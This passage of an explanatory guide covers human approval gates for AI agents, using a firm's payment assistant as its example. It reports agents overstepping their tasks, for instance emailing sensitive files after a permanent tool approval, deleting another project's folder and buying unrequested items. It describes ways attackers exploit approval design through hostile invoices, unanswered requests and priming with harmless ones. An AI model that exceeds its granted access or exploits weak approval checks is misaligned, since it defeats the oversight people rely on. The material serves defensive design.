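If the approval and the action belong to different systems, CommitGate issues a reservation, which permits one exact action, works once and expires quickly. A reservation with lifetime τ can take effect up to τ + 2ε after it is issued, even if someone withdraws the approval, where ε is the largest error in either system's clock. A longer lifetime therefore delays the point at which a withdrawal is sure to work, but a lifetime that is too short causes good actions to expire. In a test with 16 programs acting at once on separate records, over 95% of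 the actions finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. When a single program handled the same work, almost nothing finished within 100 milliseconds. Because finishing times can vary this much, an owner should measure her own system before choosing a lifetime.

The accounting firm can't make its bank consult the gate's records, so its last point of control is the moment it sends the payment. The gate can lock the payee's register entry, make the final check, send the payment and then release the lock.

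#### What the final check caught

Santos-Grueiro tested CommitGate with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents. In each run, the facts or the approval changed after the agent had asked to write to a ticket. LangChain's usual approval process applied all 28 writes that were no longer authorized, while CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs. In separate timing tests, CommitGate's checks added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro chose both the rules and the changes, so the result shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often an office would need it.

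The check can also be too strict. In these tests, an approval covered one version of the whole ticket, so changes to fields that the agent hadn't read caused three or four refusals for each model. The firm should tie a payment approval to the payee's account, the invoice amount and the payee's status. If someone corrects the payee's telephone number, the approval should remain valid.

Telling the agent about a change helps, but can't replace the final check. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs without a notice and in one of 36 with one. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the number of runs with an unauthorized change fell only from 26 to 15, mostly because it had already sent the change before the notice could arrive.

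A refusal works better if the agent has an approved alternative. In coding tasks where the instructions named a separately approved test site, the three strongest models published there in 11 of 12 runs after they lost permission to publish to the main site.

### Single requests, groups and plans

Deciding requests one at a time is safest when each has something different to check. But with five similar payments, the bookkeeper would see much the same screen five times, so it makes sense to group them.

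A group hides an exception when its heading describes what the requests have in common and the difference lies in a field that the reader can't see. "Five supplier payments, €1,846.40" could include the payment to the unknown Marlow Paper account without looking odd. The gate should therefore group only requests that it held for the same reason, and should show anything else separately:

```text
DECIDE SEPARATELY
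Marlow Paper      €186.40   Account not in register  [Open]

4 PAYMENTS OVER €200 TO REGISTERED ACCOUNTS
                  Now       Last payment
[ ] Brook Telecom €845.00   €212.00    4 times as much
[x] Hollis Print  €240.00   €236.00
[x] Tarn Software €310.00   €310.00
[x] Oakley Clean  €265.00   €265.00

[Pay selected]  [Refuse selected]  [Open selected]
```

The telephone bill belongs in the group because the gate held it for the same reason as the others, but it is unusual enough to go at the top and start unselected. The gate should look for unusual items by comparing each one with facts from its own records, such as the registered account and the last payment, because an attacker who knows how the grouping works can copy a supplier's name and choose an ordinary amount.

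European law also requires the authentication code for a batch of payments to be specific to the total amount and the payees. A regulator asked whether the code had to be specific to every account number in a file that might hold thousands. In *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, the European Banking Authority (EBA) answers that it does, and that changing, adding or removing one number invalidates the code.

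The rule still allows €500 to be moved from one payee in the batch to another, because this changes neither the total nor the list of payees. A gate should prevent this, and can do so by storing a group decision as separate approvals, each for one account and one amount. Correcting one payment then cancels only that payment's approval.

Some actions aren't safe to approve together even if each is fine by itself. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, all five models submitted two changes to the same ticket at the same time. The first change created a new version of the ticket, so the approval for the second was out of date. LangChain applied both changes, while CommitGate refused the second. At the firm, two payments might each be within the account's balance but together exceed it. The gate should check for such combinations before it offers the group for approval.

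#### Approving a whole plan

An agent can also submit a plan for approval. Asked to "Pay today's supplier invoices", the assistant might propose to read the new invoices, match them with the register, pay them and send Ann a list. If she approves this before the assistant has read anything, no invoice can have influenced the plan, but she doesn't know the amounts or the accounts. She has in effect written a pattern rule for one day, and should consider the worst payment it would allow.

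The assistant could instead read the invoices first and fill in every account and amount. Ann would then see those details, but a hostile invoice might have influenced the plan, so she should review it like any other group of requests.

Fixed plans also work poorly for some tasks. Hempel and colleagues tested CaMeL, a system that turns the user's task into a program before the agent reads any outside content. It completed 38.0% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 82.7% for the unprotected agent. Some of that loss may have come from CaMeL's security rules, since nobody could approve exceptions during the test. Plan approval is most useful for work that follows the same steps every time, such as month-end statements.

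### Order, silence and second approvers

Oldest first is a good default order, because no request can wait forever behind newer ones. A request with a real deadline may need to move up, but the deadline should come from the firm's own records, such as the payment terms in the register, because whoever writes an invoice can write "due today" on it. If one email produces many requests, the gate should show them together so that they can't hide the other requests.

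A held request needs a time limit and should be denied if no one answers in time. If unanswered requests were approved, an attacker could send one on Friday evening and wait. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. It also has a "notify" category for medium-risk actions, which go ahead while an operator is told about them. At the firm, this category would suit saving a draft but not making a payment.

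Refusing a request when it expires can also do harm. A client may have to pay a penalty, for example, if a tax payment expires in the queue. The gate should remind the approver well before the limit, then ask somebody else if there is no answer. Cloudflare's sample code reminds the approver after 4 hours and turns to a manager after 24, and another example sets a limit of seven days. These times only illustrate how to write the code. A small office might prefer to send the reminder after one hour, ask a second person after four, and let the request expire at the end of the next working day.

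When a request expires, the gate should tell the agent that nobody decided on it. Otherwise the agent might mistake the expiry for a refusal and try another way.

#### Who may approve

An approver needs authority over the action and permission to see the data. The accounting firm might set these rules:

| Request | Who may approve it |
|---|---|
| Web lookup using words from a mail | anyone who received the mail |
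| Payment over the limit to a registered account | one bookkeeper |
| New or changed payee account | two people |
| Client data to a new address | the accountant responsible for the client |
| Bank password to anyone outside the firm | nobody |

The second column also limits what the queue can display. If Ann is away and the gate passes her request to Ben, it must not show him a message that only Ann received. He may still be able to decide from the amount, the register entry and the invoice number.

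The firm asks two people to approve each new account in the register because a mistake there would have the longest effect. Once an account is registered, the payment rule will release small payments to it. Similarly, the European regulation requires a bank to authenticate the customer whenever she changes her list of trusted payees, but lets it skip this step for later payments to those on the list.

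Cloudflare's sample code for several approvers prevents the same user from approving twice, but it accepts whatever user ID the caller supplies, so one person could approve twice by entering two IDs. A builder who copies the code should take the ID from the person's login instead. The agent must not be able to call the approval function.

A second approver helps most if she checks something different. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 24.2% of harmful requests with the best layout. If two people each did the same and their mistakes were independent, about 6% of harmful requests would get past both. But two people who read the same screen are likely to miss the same things, so one should phone the supplier while the other compares the invoice with the firm's order.

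### How much reviewers can handle

Suppose a decision takes 45 seconds on average, somewhat longer than the volunteers took, to allow for interrupted work. Without labels or pattern rules, the firm's 120 daily requests would take

120 × 45 seconds = 90 minutes.

The remaining 20 requests take 15 minutes. A ten-minute call to a supplier takes as long as 13 ordinary requests, so a day with one such call takes about 24 minutes.

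At a larger office, someone might review requests all day. In eight hours, one person could decide at most 640 requests at this speed, but the queue would become slow well before that. If requests arrive at random and decision times vary randomly around the average, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a decision begins:

average wait = 45 seconds × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time in use.

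| Requests in eight hours | Share of time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 19% | 10 seconds |
| 320 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 512 | 80% | 3 minutes |
| 576 | 90% | 7 minutes |
| 608 | 95% | 14 minutes |

Increasing the number of requests from 576 to 608 adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the wait. Requests arrive in bunches, and a reviewer can't use quiet periods to decide requests that haven't arrived yet. When she has little free time left, one bunch is still waiting when the next arrives. She could shorten the queue by hurrying, but she would then give each request less attention.

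The accounting firm is far from this limit. How long its requests wait depends mainly on how often someone opens the queue. If a bookkeeper checks it every four hours, a request waits two hours on average, and if she checks every hour, it waits 30 minutes. Hiring another reviewer would make less difference than setting a regular time to check the queue.

AWS recommends monitoring the number of waiting requests. The owner should also watch the age of the oldest request, because the count is the same whether five requests arrived this morning or have been waiting since Friday. Expired requests are more informative if she separates those that nobody opened from those that somebody opened but left undecided. Unopened requests suggest that they are going to the wrong person or that nobody is available, while opened ones suggest that the request lacked a fact the reviewer needed.

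Decision time should run from opening a request to answering it, excluding time on hold for a phone call. If it falls whenever the queue grows, people are probably rushing. The owner should also count approvals that fail the final check. A few failures are normal, but if many are caused by harmless changes, such as a corrected telephone number, the check covers facts that don't matter to the decision.

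## Turning one approval into a standing rule, and withdrawing it

Some requests in the accounting firm's queue recur. Oakley Clean, the firm's cleaning company, bills it €265 a week, which is over the payment rule's €200 limit, so a bookkeeper has to approve the same payment every week. After a month or two she will want a button that approves these payments automatically. Many agents offer one, usually called "Always allow".

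The button turns a decision about one flow into a rule for flows nobody has seen. The bookkeeper checked the amount and account number on one bill. If the gate records only that she allowed a payment, the record omits everything she checked.

Li and colleagues show how a permanent approval can go wrong. An agent answering a product inquiry asks to search the user's files for prices. The user, tired of prompts, allows the search tool permanently. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home directory, then emails sensitive files from it with a mail tool that the user has also approved. No prompt appears because the software checks only the tools' names. Claude Code can tie such a permission to one project folder, but while the agent works in that project, the tool can still search anywhere.

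A remembered approval is a pattern rule made from a decision on one request, so it has to keep some details of the request and drop others. A rule that keeps every detail of a bill payment will never match again, because the next bill has a new invoice number, while a rule that keeps only the tool's name releases every payment the bank tool can make.

### Remembering who may receive what

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which stores each decision as a type of private data, an outside party, and "allow" or "deny". Suppose a user asks an agent to check her in for a flight. GAAP starts with no stored decisions, so it asks her whether the airline may receive her date of birth and rewards number, and saves her answers. For her next flight, it asks only about data the airline hasn't received before, such as the new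 confirmation number. She can also allow a disclosure "just once", in which case GAAP stores no permission.

For each tool, somebody writes notes that define what counts as one party. The notes for email make every address a separate party, so GAAP can request permission for `user@example.com` to receive `feedback.txt`. Without them, it would have to request permission for everyone the agent can email to receive every file.

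This method suits facts that don't change. Once an airline has a passenger's date of birth, sending it again reveals nothing new, so one approval can reasonably cover every later flight. The method is riskier when information can change but keeps the same name. If the accounting firm approved sending `accounts.xlsx` to a client's bank for a loan application, the stored permission would still apply after an accountant added next year's figures. GAAP's permissions have no purpose, amount or end date. They also control only what information is shared, so a permission to send the bank an invoice wouldn't limit how much the assistant could pay.

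Stanley and colleagues ran 20 different tasks in a row, including ordering food and scheduling a meeting, to measure how much storing decisions reduces permission requests. GAAP needed 85 permissions when it discarded decisions after each task and 55 when it kept them. Because GAAP can combine several questions into one prompt, the user would have seen 58 prompts without stored decisions and 39 with them. That is still about two prompts per task, although someone who repeats the same few tasks would probably save more. Conseca, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy, requested permission only about five times, but it let some planted attacks leak private data. GAAP stopped them all.

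### Remembering a boundary around a call

ConLeash, the gate for MCP tools built by Li and colleagues, keeps more of the request by turning each approval into a boundary with four parts: input location, output location, data sensitivity and effects.

To decide whether a later call falls inside a boundary, ConLeash puts locations in order:

exact file ⊑ parent folder ⊑ local disk

internal network ⊑ external network

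Here x ⊑ y means that permission for y includes permission for x. The agent's own context, where it keeps what it has read, is a separate location. Sensitivity and effects are sets, so permission to read and write includes permission to read. If a call has input i, output o, sensitivity s and effects e, and an approved boundary has i′, o′, s′ and e′, then the call is inside the boundary only if

i ⊑ i′, o ⊑ o′, s ⊆ s′ and e ⊆ e′.

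Suppose a user has let a coding agent read `main.py` and `utils.py`, and has accepted a rule covering their folder. The first row below is the approved boundary, and the others are later calls:

| | Input | Output | Sensitivity | Effects | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved boundary | parent folder | agent's context | not sensitive | read | |
| Read another source file there | exact file | agent's context | not sensitive | read | allow |
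| Read `.env`, a password file there | parent folder | agent's context | sensitive | read | ask |
| Read `/etc/shadow`, the system's password file | local disk | agent's context | sensitive | read | ask |

The source file passes all four comparisons. The `.env` file is in the approved folder but fails on sensitivity, and one failure is enough to prevent a match. The system's password file fails on both sensitivity and location.

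If several rules cover a call, the narrowest one applies. For example, a user might also have a rule that allows reading and writing anywhere on the disk, but the folder rule would take precedence for the first call because its boundary lies inside the larger one. If the narrowest rules conflict, or no rule covers the call, ConLeash prompts the user.

When ConLeash prompts the user, it offers rules of increasing breadth. For a file in a project, the user might choose between a rule for that file, its folder or the whole source tree. Li and colleagues suggest that an ideal set of rules could be the smallest one that reproduces the user's past answers. This favors broad rules, because one rule for a folder can replace two rules for files in it, even if the folder also holds a third file the user has never made a decision about. Letting the user choose is safer, provided she reads the options.

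The top-level location classes are also very broad. "External network" covers the internet, so an accounting firm could not use it to separate one client from another. ConLeash can add a pattern for a particular folder or address to the boundary, and the firm would need such a pattern for nearly every rule.

#### How well it worked

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls for 13 MCP servers. In most sequences, the agent works within an approved boundary for a while and then crosses it. ConLeash released 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of the escalations. But a language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers worked out the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure, so the test mostly measures how reliably ConLeash describes a call. It can't show whether the boundaries match what users want.

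The 50 real sessions, from six developers at two companies, are better evidence. ConLeash caught 278 of their 291 boundary crossings, whereas a permanent approval for each tool would have caught none and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. In one session, an agent working on project A deleted a folder in project B, and auto mode allowed this as an ordinary file operation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode screens for dangerous actions rather than departures from earlier approvals. Crossings also aren't always harmful. The sessions averaged about six each, and the developers may well have wanted many of them.

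ConLeash also depends on a language model to describe each call. Code rejects descriptions that contain unknown terms and makes the decision, but it can't check whether a valid description is true. In tests with several servers, the model sometimes described a later call more strictly than the approved one, causing an unnecessary prompt. Describing a call too loosely would let it run outside the approved boundary. The model also takes 4.69 seconds per call, far longer than the decision itself, although Li and colleagues expect preparing and storing descriptions in advance to remove most of the delay. The accounting firm's gate doesn't need the model for payments, because the account number and the amount are in named fields.

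Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and an ordinary interface with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow", and 15 preferred ConLeash. They made 46.3% of their decisions permanent in ConLeash, compared with 13.3% in the ordinary interface. ConLeash let 41.9% of the tool calls through without a prompt because they fell within boundaries it had remembered. Li and colleagues argue that the extra permanent approvals improved security because each one had a boundary. That is plausible, but a boundary can still be wider than the person intended, and making more decisions permanent doesn't alone show that people chose well.

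### Rules about consequences

People who don't write software may find folders and network locations hard to judge. Yan gave them four categories instead: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and if an action belongs to several categories, the strictest choice applies. One rule can then cover tools from many makers.

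Yan built software in which a language model sorts tools into categories based on each tool's name, description and list of possible arguments. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan considers this too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself. The software also categorizes each tool as a whole, so it can't distinguish a harmless call from a risky one to the same tool.

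An experiment in August 2026 avoided this problem by using fixed categories, which Yan had checked in advance. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly about her trip.

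One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model released eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. The last group began by writing a rule for each of the four categories:

| | Approval of every action | Model reviewer | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
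| Approval rate when such an action caused a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than the group that reviewed every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 percentage points less than the group with the model reviewer (95% interval 3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The model had passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so the second comparison is also mainly between the decisions of two groups of people.

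The rules had so little effect because most of them left the decision to the person. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 "never" and 10 "allow". The 35 participants who wrote them faced a total of 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who explicitly approved 133. These approved actions made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

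The experiment doesn't show why these participants approved so much. Fatigue seems unlikely, because they saw fewer prompts than the people who approved every action. Their approval rate is probably higher because it leaves out anyone whose "never" rule had already blocked the action. But that can't explain why a lower share of overreach was blocked overall, since automatic blocks count toward that share. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the people assigned at random.

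#### Would narrower rules do better?

The experiment tested only broad rules, which participants wrote before they had seen the assistant do anything, so it doesn't show that standing rules fail in general. An "allow" rule for spending would cover both the airport ride the user had asked for and the lounge pass she hadn't, and a "never" rule would block both. Before writing their rules, participants had judged two examples from each category, and in 66 of 140 cases they gave the two examples different answers. A rule that names a recipient or an amount could treat such examples differently.

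Breadth is probably only part of the explanation. All the simulated actions that accessed private data went beyond the task, so a "never" rule for that category wouldn't have blocked anything the task needed. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't know what the assistant would try, so it was reasonable to keep the decision open.

Yan proposes that software could turn repeated approvals for one recipient into a rule for that recipient, while still asking for approval for new recipients. The experiment did not test this. A rule made after an approval starts from a real case, but the next case may differ. Yan cites a test of Janus, a system that broadens single decisions into rules. In that test, which used simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

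### The rules people actually write

Developers who use Claude Code seem to have the opposite problem. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 43% had interpreter rules and another 5% had rules that allow any command. If these are all shares of active users, as seems to be the case, only about one in thirty of those who had written a shell rule had neither kind. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

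In addition, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic doesn't report the two groups separately, and it published the figures to support making its model reviewer the default. The figures also don't show how often a broad rule led to harm, but they suggest that people who have to write their own rules to stop the prompts choose rules that stop nearly all of them.

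People may accept narrower rules if the software drafts them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% of practitioners were more willing to grant access when it had a clear boundary, and 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. Participants in the ConLeash study also readily accepted limited permissions when the interface offered them. No study has measured whether such rules prevent harm over months of real work, so the owner of a gate has to judge each rule by the actions it could release.

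### Offering the narrowest useful rule

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises builders to limit every standing approval to a specific command, form of arguments or resource. Riskier operations should either be ineligible for standing approval or need reconfirmation at set intervals, and nobody should grant standing approval for a whole type of operation without limiting its arguments. AWS also notes that a standing approval moves human judgment to the time when someone grants it. The person granting it should therefore spend more time on it than on an ordinary request.

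In the ConLeash study, 13 of the 16 people said they used "Always allow" simply to get rid of prompts, which is a good reason to keep that button out of the approval prompt. The accounting firm's gate can instead collect possible rules and show them to the owner once a week. The owner should decide, because a rule made from one bookkeeper's approval will also approve requests that would have gone to her colleagues.

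The gate might suggest a rule after four approvals with the same source, operation and destination. It shouldn't create the rule itself, no matter how many approvals there are. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a preference. An attacker could also send a few harmless requests first so that a harmful one gets through later. For some requests, the gate should never suggest a rule. At the firm, these include adding a payee and changing a payee's account.

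To draft the rule, the gate compares the approved requests field by field. It keeps each value that was always the same and loosens the others only as far as the approved cases require. Oakley Clean's bills always came by office mail, were for €265 and were paid to the same registered account. Only the invoice number and the date differed. The draft therefore fixes the source, the operation and the account, sets the limit at €265, and leaves the invoice number open. The gate also sets a frequency limit of one payment in seven days, based on the spacing of the bills.

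Before the owner accepts the draft, the gate should apply it to past requests and show her the result. In the last 12 weeks, or 60 working days, the firm's gate held 300 payments. Thirteen were for Oakley Clean: 12 weekly bills and a duplicate that a bookkeeper refused. The preview could compare the draft with some broader rules:

| Rule | Held payments it would have released | Of these, refused by a person | Most it could pay in seven days |
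|---|---|---|---|
| Oakley Clean, up to €265, once in seven days | 10 | 0 | €265 |
| Oakley Clean, any amount | 13 | 1 | no limit |
| Any registered supplier, up to €300 | 140 | 4 | no limit |
| Every payment | 300 | 22 | no limit |

The narrow rule would have missed two real bills because they came a day early, so a bookkeeper would still have had to approve them. Catching the duplicate is worth that little extra work.

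The preview should let the owner open each payment the rule would have released, starting with the ones a person refused. A clean preview doesn't prove that a rule is safe, because past requests may not include an attack. The human decisions may also have been careless, as most were when Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into the work of 1,053 testers. Because of these weaknesses, the table also includes the most money each rule could release.

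For Oakley Clean, the worst case is easy to accept because the money could go only to the cleaning company. If an attacker used up the week's allowance with a forged bill, the real bill would become an approval request, and the bookkeeper would see that the firm had already paid.

The benefit is also small, since the ten requests would have taken seven and a half minutes over 12 weeks at 45 seconds each. Twenty similar rules would remove about three of the firm's 20 daily requests, but they would also let the assistant pay up to 20 × €265 = €5,300 more a week without approval. Each rule looks harmless by itself, so whenever the gate offers another one, it should show the owner the new weekly total that the assistant could pay without approval.

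### Setting an end date

The rule for Oakley Clean also needs an end date. ConLeash has no way to express a permission such as "allow for today", so a builder who copies its design has to add the dates. The accounting firm could store the new rule like this:

```text
RULE 14       PAY OAKLEY CLEAN

Source        Office mail
Destination   Oakley Clean's account in the register
Operation     Pay one invoice
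Amount        Up to €265, once in seven days
Made from     Four approvals, 17 September to 8 October
Accepted by   Owner, 9 October
Ends          31 December, or earlier if
              - the register entry for the account changes
              - the rule releases nothing for four weeks
```

The two early endings cover changes that a fixed expiry date would miss. If someone replaces Oakley Clean's account number, the next payment goes back to a person for approval, even though the register already contains the new account. Four weeks without a payment suggests that the arrangement has ended, and an attacker could still exploit the unused rule even though it no longer saves the firm any work.

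When a rule expires, the gate should again require a person's approval for the payments the rule covered. It should notify the owner a week or two beforehand and show her what the rule has released since she accepted it, so that she can use that evidence to decide whether to renew it. Twenty rules that each last three months need 80 renewals a year, or about one every three working days, which the firm can manage. If the rules lasted only a week, the owner would spend more time on renewals than the bookkeepers had spent on the payments.

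### Withdrawing a rule

Sometimes the owner needs to stop a rule before its end date, and many systems make this difficult. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission. Two of these allowed changes only between sessions. Two other systems updated their policies from the user's decisions but gave her no way to prevent or reverse the updates. MCP has no mechanism for withdrawing consent, so each application has to supply its own.

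Commercial agents generally did better, but when Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way in the app to take back access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but reopened old sessions still had it. As far as they could tell, the only ways to remove access permanently were to use the operating system's controls or uninstall the app.

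A rule that is switched off temporarily can take effect again, so it has not been withdrawn. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, ignores interpreter rules but leaves them in the settings file. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, perhaps months after she last thought about them.

Suppose Oakley Clean phones to say that someone has broken into its bank account. The owner should be able to withdraw the rule in one step, from the list of rules or from any payment it released. The gate and the owner then have several things to do:

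1. The gate stops using the rule immediately, in open sessions as well as new ones.
2. It returns to the queue any payment that the rule has approved but the gate hasn't yet sent.
3. It lists other rules that would still release the same payment. The firm's general payment rule covers registered accounts up to €200, so the assistant could still pay Oakley Clean a smaller bill.
4. The owner decides whether asking is enough. Withdrawing an allow rule only restores the default, and a hurried bookkeeper could still approve the payment. While the account is in a thief's hands, the owner needs a deny rule for it, which also overrides the general payment rule.
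5. The gate shows her everything the rule has released, because withdrawing it doesn't bring back money or data. She can then ask the bank to recall a recent payment. In GAAP, the log of past disclosures remains after the user deletes a permission, so she can still find out who received what.
6. She runs the last payment through the gate again in test mode. The answer should now be "deny", or "ask" if she has only withdrawn the rule.

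## How approval fatigue sets in, and what reduces it

Once the owner withdraws a rule, the payments it covered go back to the bookkeepers for approval. That protects the firm only if the bookkeepers check what they approve, and people who answer many requests, most of them harmless, tend to check them less carefully over time. This decline in attention, called approval fatigue, has at least three causes: habit, the rarity of bad requests, and pressure to finish. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

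### Habit

People may stop reading a kind of request after approving it many times. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". In their survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. Only three of the 16 people who tried ConLeash told Li and colleagues that they read prompts carefully. Salerno and colleagues relate such habits to research on browser warnings, which found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, and that its presentation affects how they respond.

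Medicine has better measurements. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite earlier findings that doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. To find out why, they analyzed the records of 112 clinicians at health centers in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a patient a vaccine. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders, while acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%.

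Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. The first is that clinicians get used to an alert, so they should respond well to a new one at first and then less and less. Responses to six newly introduced reminders showed no such decline. The second is that clinicians receive too much uninformative material, so they should accept fewer alerts as the number of alerts and the share of repeats rise. The data on reminders fit this explanation well. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats (reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year) was associated with a 10% lower rate.

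These are comparisons between clinicians, not an experiment, and they measure how often people accepted a reminder, not how often they were right to. People may still respond less to some alerts simply because they have become familiar with them. Ancker and colleagues mention another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But if repetition is the main cause of fatigue, the weekly request to pay Oakley Clean, besides taking 45 seconds of a bookkeeper's time at the accounting firm, also led her to expect nothing new from requests.

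### Rarity

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. At 20 requests a day, the firm's bookkeepers would see one about every ten weeks. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time and could go weeks without any sign that they were doing the job badly.

Ancker and colleagues point out that human-factors researchers have long known that false alarms make people respond less to alarms, and they treat an uninformative alert as much the same as a false alarm. To a reviewer, a request to approve a harmless flow is also a false alarm.

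The experiments with AI agents loosely fit this explanation. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, and volunteers refused between 45% and 76% of those, depending on the layout. In Yan's experiment, seven of 18 actions went beyond the task, and the people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session and refused it 13.6% of the time. The tasks, prompts and harms differed so much between experiments that rarity can't explain the whole gap in refusal rates. An experiment that changed only the share of bad requests would show how much rarity explains.

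### Pressure

A person may know how to judge a request but not have time to do it. A practitioner with three hours to deliver something told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything". Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) also named time pressure, and described dismissing alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. Approval prompts have the same problem because they appear when the agent needs an answer, even if the person is busy with something else.

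Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload, which they measured as the number of patients and visits a clinician had in a year. That doesn't contradict the interviews, because a yearly total doesn't measure how hurried a clinician was when an alert appeared. The finding suggests that a busy office can review requests well if it sets aside quiet time for them, which is easier with a queue than with prompts that interrupt other work.

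### Careful people approve carelessly too

Fatigue also affects people who are careful and know the risks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%). Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

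Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness surely doesn't make people careless, and some other difference between the groups probably explains the result, but an owner has little reason to expect much from a talk about security.

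In the developers' self-reports, those who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of a file have changed, were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven action types, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Other users stop reviewing altogether. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Estimates of how well people review prompts exclude these users.

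### What a high approval rate can't show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the company was reporting 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, more than Claude Code's users do. In 12 weeks, the accounting firm's bookkeepers refused 22 of 300 held payments and approved the other 93%, and every one of those decisions may have been correct.

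The refusal rate mixes three quantities:

refusal rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f,

where b is the share of requests that are bad, c is the share of bad ones the reviewer catches, and f is the share of good ones she refuses. A refusal rate of 3% fits a perfect reviewer who meets three bad requests in every hundred. It equally fits a poor one who meets one in 1,000, misses most of them, and refuses 3% of the harmless requests because she wants the work done another way.

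Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, against 3% of single permission requests. This shows that they are willing to refuse when they have something to judge, but not that they are good at spotting danger, because they can also reject a plan for being clumsy, too ambitious or not what they had in mind. Rejecting a plan also tends to interrupt less, because plans usually arrive before the work starts.

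To learn whether reviewers are paying attention, somebody has to slip in a request whose right answer is already known.

### The test with one dangerous command

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's model reviewer.

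The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The model reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the person had approved, and the person stopped six that it had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Model stopped it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

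If both had to agree before a command could run, they would have stopped 943. Adding the person raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

That is less than one would expect from two reviewers who make unrelated mistakes. The model missed 116 commands, and if people had caught 13.6% of those too, they would have added about 16 catches, but they added only six. Most of the commands people caught were apparently obvious enough for the model to catch as well.

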